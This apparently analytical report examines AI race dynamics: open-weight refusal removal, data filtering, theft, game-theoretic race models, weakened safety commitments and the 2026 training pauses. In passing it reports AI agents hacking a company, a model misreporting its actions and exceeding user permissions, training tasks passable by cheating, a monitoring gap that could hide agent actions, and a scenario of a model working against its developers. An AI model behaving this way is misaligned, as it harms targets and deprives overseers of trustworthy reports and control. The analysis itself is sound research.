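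Anyone who holds a model's weights can train away its refusals, but AISI's testers did not need to do so with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model occasionally refused a request and then complied when they repeated it. Tests of how often an open model refuses therefore show only the minimum that a determined user could get from it.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training text is harder to undo. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The models did about as well on other subjects as models trained on unfiltered text. They resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, over ten times as much as other safeguards had withstood.

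That much further training would take only about nine hours on a single H100 chip, so the cost of computing would not stop anyone. The obstacle is still finding the right texts, which is easier for a state with its own biologists than for an amateur.

Filtering is probably less effective against hacking, because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which developers want to keep. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, considers removing offensive material from the training text a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but says "it's not perfect".

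### Who can build, copy or only run a model

Epoch estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. About 5,500 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could do that in a month. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost around $8 million. A rich criminal gang could afford that, but it would also need experienced researchers, good data and enough computing power for experiments before the final run.

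Companies with those resources can build their own models and improve them by distillation. The lag of four to eight months applies to these less restricted developers.

A few **states** have leading AI companies within their borders and can ask or order them to provide a model without limits. These states can also try to steal model weights, which would cut the lag to almost nothing. Most other governments are in roughly the same position as a private customer.

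**Criminal groups** mostly use models that others have published. They can download a model, remove its refusals and run it on rented servers. They are as far behind as the best open model they can afford to run.

**Individuals and small groups** can do the same on a smaller scale. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year, so someone who relies on a home computer is perhaps a few months behind the gangs.

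If Chinese companies stop publishing their best weights, criminals and individuals will fall further behind the frontier, though they will keep every model they have already downloaded. The companies themselves will not fall further behind for this reason, and neither will a government that can get the unpublished versions from them.

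## Does competition make careful developers loosen their limits?

A careful developer may loosen or drop its limits to keep up with a rival, even if the rival has not stolen or copied anything. Researchers have modelled when this would happen, and the conduct of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 gives some evidence of whether it does.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety.

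A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one wins, and its safety depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team:

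s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, its only rival's is 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. The rival then has nothing to gain by overtaking. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. To win, it would have to cut its safety to just under 0.3, which would make its expected payoff slightly less than 0.3.

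If the leader raised its safety to 0.8, the rival would overtake it, because the rival could win with safety of almost 0.5, which is worth more than the 0.4 it would get by staying behind. Both teams would be better off if the leader chose 0.8 and the rival held back, since the leader would get 0.8 instead of 0.6 and the rival 0.4 instead of 0.3. But the leader doesn't choose 0.8 because it can't trust the rival to hold back.

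### Hostility, numbers and knowledge

If enmity in this example rises from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Companies could also agree in advance to share very large profits, an idea that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies with the same model.

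The formulas also give the chance of disaster averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. The table uses μ = 1, which means the largest possible difference in capability matters as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
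| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When capabilities are public, the danger rises because the best two teams are likely to be closer in capability. The average gap between them is a third of the full capability range with two teams and a sixth with five. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

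In this model, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its safety. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Developers now compare their released AI systems on public tests every few weeks, so they know much more about where they stand.

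Public knowledge can be better or worse than private knowledge, depending on the other conditions. In the table it is never worse, and it is better when enmity is low, because a leader that sees a wide gap has less reason to take risks. But with two teams, μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, public knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 3% to about 10%.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model lets each team choose only once, assumes that all teams are equally hostile, and leaves out customers, courts and regulators. The mechanism is more believable than the numbers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how it would work among companies. A company that spends less on safety improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to spend less too. This could continue until winning is barely worthwhile.

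### What theft does to the leader

If spies raise the rival's capability in the two-team example from 0.6 to 0.8, the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1. The leader's safety then falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%. If the rival catches up completely, the leader has no room for precautions. Distillation or hiring a well-informed employee has the same effect if it closes the gap by the same amount. Theft may also make the two sides more hostile. If enmity rose to 1 while the gap shrank to 0.1, the leader's safety would be only 0.1.

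These results assume that the leader knows about the theft. If it doesn't, it keeps its safety at 0.6, and the rival can win with safety of almost 0.5. The chance of disaster is then about 50%, which is worse than the original 40% but much better than the 80% when the leader knows. Telling a developer that it has lost its lead could therefore do more harm than the theft, which complicates the case for having companies find and report thefts.

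The result is not a good reason to keep thefts quiet, though. The model has only one round, so it leaves out that a developer that discovers a break-in can stop the next one. It also assumes that the thief takes as many precautions as it can while still winning. A less restricted developer might take almost none, and the danger would then be high whether or not the victim had noticed the theft.

### Where later models disagree

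Real developers release a new model every few months and can react to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face the same risk of disaster. Each chooses how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. The firms race perpetually if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a moderate pace.

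Secrecy therefore helps safety in the one-round race, because a leader that learns of a close rival takes fewer safety precautions. It hurts safety when the race continues over many rounds, because each firm needs to see that the other is still holding back. Armstrong and colleagues noted in 2013 that secrecy could get in the way of trust.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) accounts for the delay before competitors can see what a firm has built internally. If a developer could gain one month of progress on its rivals for each month it broke an agreement, a two-month delay would let it gain two months before they noticed. A six-month delay would let it gain about as much as the estimated American lead over China. This supports Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside the companies, where they could see models before release.

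The models also differ on whether a greater danger slows the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that developers will race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". Suppose launching a system carries a 20% chance of catastrophe whoever does it, and a rival will launch tomorrow if the leader doesn't launch today. The leader faces the same 20% risk either way, so only the prize affects its decision. But if the rival might also wait, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, the leader's waiting lowers the total risk, and a larger danger gives it a stronger reason to wait.

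More companies could make such trust harder to build. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that, when an industry's total resources are fixed, dividing the industry among more firms causes more of those resources to go towards speed.

Better safety research can make these races more dangerous, as Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe showed in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). Suppose a trailing developer gets a payoff of 0.6 by leaving the race to a careful leader whose system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If it rushed, it would win a prize worth 1 but run a 50% risk of disaster, so rushing is worth only 0.5 and it stays out. A new safety method then cuts the risk of rushing to 30%. Rushing is now worth 0.7, so the trailing developer rushes, and the overall chance of disaster rises from 5% to 30%. Cutting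 the risk to 3% would have made everyone safer, so the danger comes from improvements that make rushing worthwhile but leave it riskier than the careful leader's system.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research. A developer is safe as long as it can handle systems at least as capable as the one it has built. AI systems can do some of the safety research needed to handle the next generation. If 500 of them work on it for a year before that generation arrives, they do 500 system-years of work, but if racing halves the time, they do only 250. The developer has then done less safety research at every stage. A leader could make up the loss by stopping later, if its lead is long enough and it does stop.

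### The safety tax, and when limits pay

*To regulate or not* (2019) models the safety tax as a direct cost plus a loss of speed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its use of computing power, which suggests how large the tax can be. If that increase applied to all of OpenAI's work, and computing power was what limited its speed, a 12-month project would take 14.4 months. A developer with a lead of six or seven months would lose more than a third of it on such a project, unless its rivals were slowed by the same amount.

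The tax is also likely to rise steeply with the level of protection. Anthropic found its present safeguards feasible at a reasonable cost, but thinks the strongest ones in its earlier policy might be impossible without collective action. Competition is therefore likely to interfere most with precautions that no developer has taken yet.

Developers can also profit from keeping their limits. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models developers that share a market in proportion to their speed, but one that ignores safety may be found out and earn nothing. Suppose the market is worth 10 and precautions cost 0.5. Two careful developers earn 4.5 each. If one of them skips the precautions and moves 1.5 times as fast, it earns 6 unless customers find out. Skipping them is more profitable on average only if the chance of exposure is below 25%.

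Commercial pressure of this kind rewards the precautions that customers notice. A business will avoid an AI agent that deletes its files or lies about what it has done. It has much less reason to pay for better protection of the model's weights, because a theft by a foreign government would not make the service it receives worse. Some safeguards protect a developer's business in less obvious ways, as when Anthropic's limits on hacking requests disrupted Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable. But security against spies mostly benefits people who aren't customers, so the market alone will probably provide too little of it.

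### Weaker promises

Even before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it had made that promise depend more on what its rivals did. According to Williams and Freund, the first policy, in 2023, allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed an exception if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

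Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers could no longer do useful safety research. This resembles the reasoning in the race models. But the company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it weakened the promise because it expected competition to become a problem later.

Anthropic had other reasons besides competition. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the American government had moved slowly on safety. Williams and Freund add that under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could force a damaging pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. Still, a pause would have hurt the company much less if no rival could have used it to get ahead.

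The change did not lower any protection already in place. Williams and Freund worry more that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting Anthropic's new risk reports. Companies have copied Anthropic before, but by adding safety commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and others followed. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", though governments were also pressing companies to publish such plans.

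In April 2025, OpenAI added its own exception to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It promised first to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

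A careless release by a rival makes the check on overall risk easier to pass. If one public system already helps people build a weapon, a second one adds less danger. That may be true of any single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. So far, OpenAI does not seem to have announced that it has loosened its limits because of a rival's release, and in August 2026 it began rewriting the framework.

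### The pauses of 2026

Both companies also held back work they could have continued. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes that company's pauses. For OpenAI, the main accounts are OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

| Company and time | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
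| Anthropic, April | Changes to the tasks and reward systems used in training | About a month |
| Anthropic, from April | Most new product features; about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | Most teams had finished by early summer |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some tasks |
| OpenAI, summer | Some frontier training, including some for its Astra model | Two weeks; a large run waited until 28 August |
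| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Until 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |

OpenAI's summer pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's framework required it to slow down until it had suitable safeguards. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said staff could not continue the affected training until the training met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. So a written limit delayed valuable work even though competition was close.

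Outsiders know little about what the pause cost OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "incurred great cost" in improving its safeguards. Experts told the magazine that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is less than a fifth of the reported cost of training GPT-4, so the lost time probably mattered more. OpenAI continued its smaller training runs and its work on products during the pause.

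Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a larger sacrifice, because the model was nearly ready to sell. It was worse than earlier models at reporting honestly what it had done and at staying within the user's permission, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, so not all of its spending was lost. It also had another model to sell. According to 梁 (2026) in *你放假，AI在进化*, the company introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, which was almost as good at programming and using a computer and cost a fifth as much. The same article reports that some investment bank analysts thought the cancellation made commercial sense, because an accident could have led to customer claims and regulatory penalties.

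There is little evidence that rivals took advantage of the cancellation. Anthropic, the closest American competitor, released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day the news broke, but it must have prepared that launch well before. 吕 (2026) notes in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* that Anthropic gave the new model hacking safeguards it had previously kept for stronger models. Anthropic therefore added a limit when loosening its limits might have helped it most.

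In August, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, it disclosed that it had recently paused some of its own higher-risk training. Both companies were therefore holding back some work at about the same time, apparently without an agreement. This would have reduced what either could gain from the other's delay.

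A longer pause might have had a different result. Estimates of how far followers lag behind the leaders differ by months, so they could not reliably show a two-week change. The pauses also followed embarrassing accidents, when OpenAI faced a lawsuit from Florida's attorney general and a Senate hearing. A developer that privately discovers a danger faces much less of that pressure. Still, the simplest race model predicts that two nearly equal rivals will take almost no precautions, and these two took some expensive ones.

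Competition may do more harm by making developers rush than by making them decide to loosen their limits. Anthropic had not loosened any rule, but by spring 2026 it was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them. During the April freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use, including some tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some warnings from its automated checks. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to its models' later break-ins.

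Outsiders also have to take the companies' word that they fixed the problems before resuming. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this by late October.

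### Scenarios and war games

No developer is publicly known to have lost a frontier model to a rival state, so people have used fiction and role-play to explore how a leading developer would react. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American company's model in early 2027. The American government tightens security and attacks the Chinese project's computers, while the company speeds up its research.

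Later that year, the company's researchers find evidence that a newer model is working against them. The company's leaders must decide whether to keep using the model, with the Chinese project close behind. In one ending they keep using it, and humanity eventually loses control. In the other they slow down, and the government helps by giving the company most of its American competitors' computing power, which lengthens its lead.

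The story closely follows the logic of the two-team race, in which theft shrinks the lead and a smaller lead leaves the leader less room for caution. But its writers chose each event, so the agreement is not independent evidence that a real company would behave this way. The story is more useful for identifying decisions to prepare for, such as who would have the authority to stop using a suspect model and what evidence they would need.

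In the role-playing exercise *Intelligence Rising*, participants make decisions as governments and AI companies. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described what its organisers had seen in 43 games over four years. AI races tended to destabilise the simulated world, and computer security was critical. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last.

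Those games show that sensible people can talk themselves into a race even when they understand the danger, but not how likely this is in reality. The designers decide how much extra investment in safety slows a team down and how often espionage succeeds, which are among the main facts in dispute. Players also know that the game will end in a few hours and that nobody will die if they are reckless, so they have less reason than a real company to protect their reputation or be careful.

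Organisers could learn more by running the same exercise with and without a theft, choosing at random which groups experience one, and comparing how often the leading team cuts its safety work. If they split 43 games roughly in half, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more. They would also be measuring workshop participants, who may be more or less cautious than the executives and officials they play.
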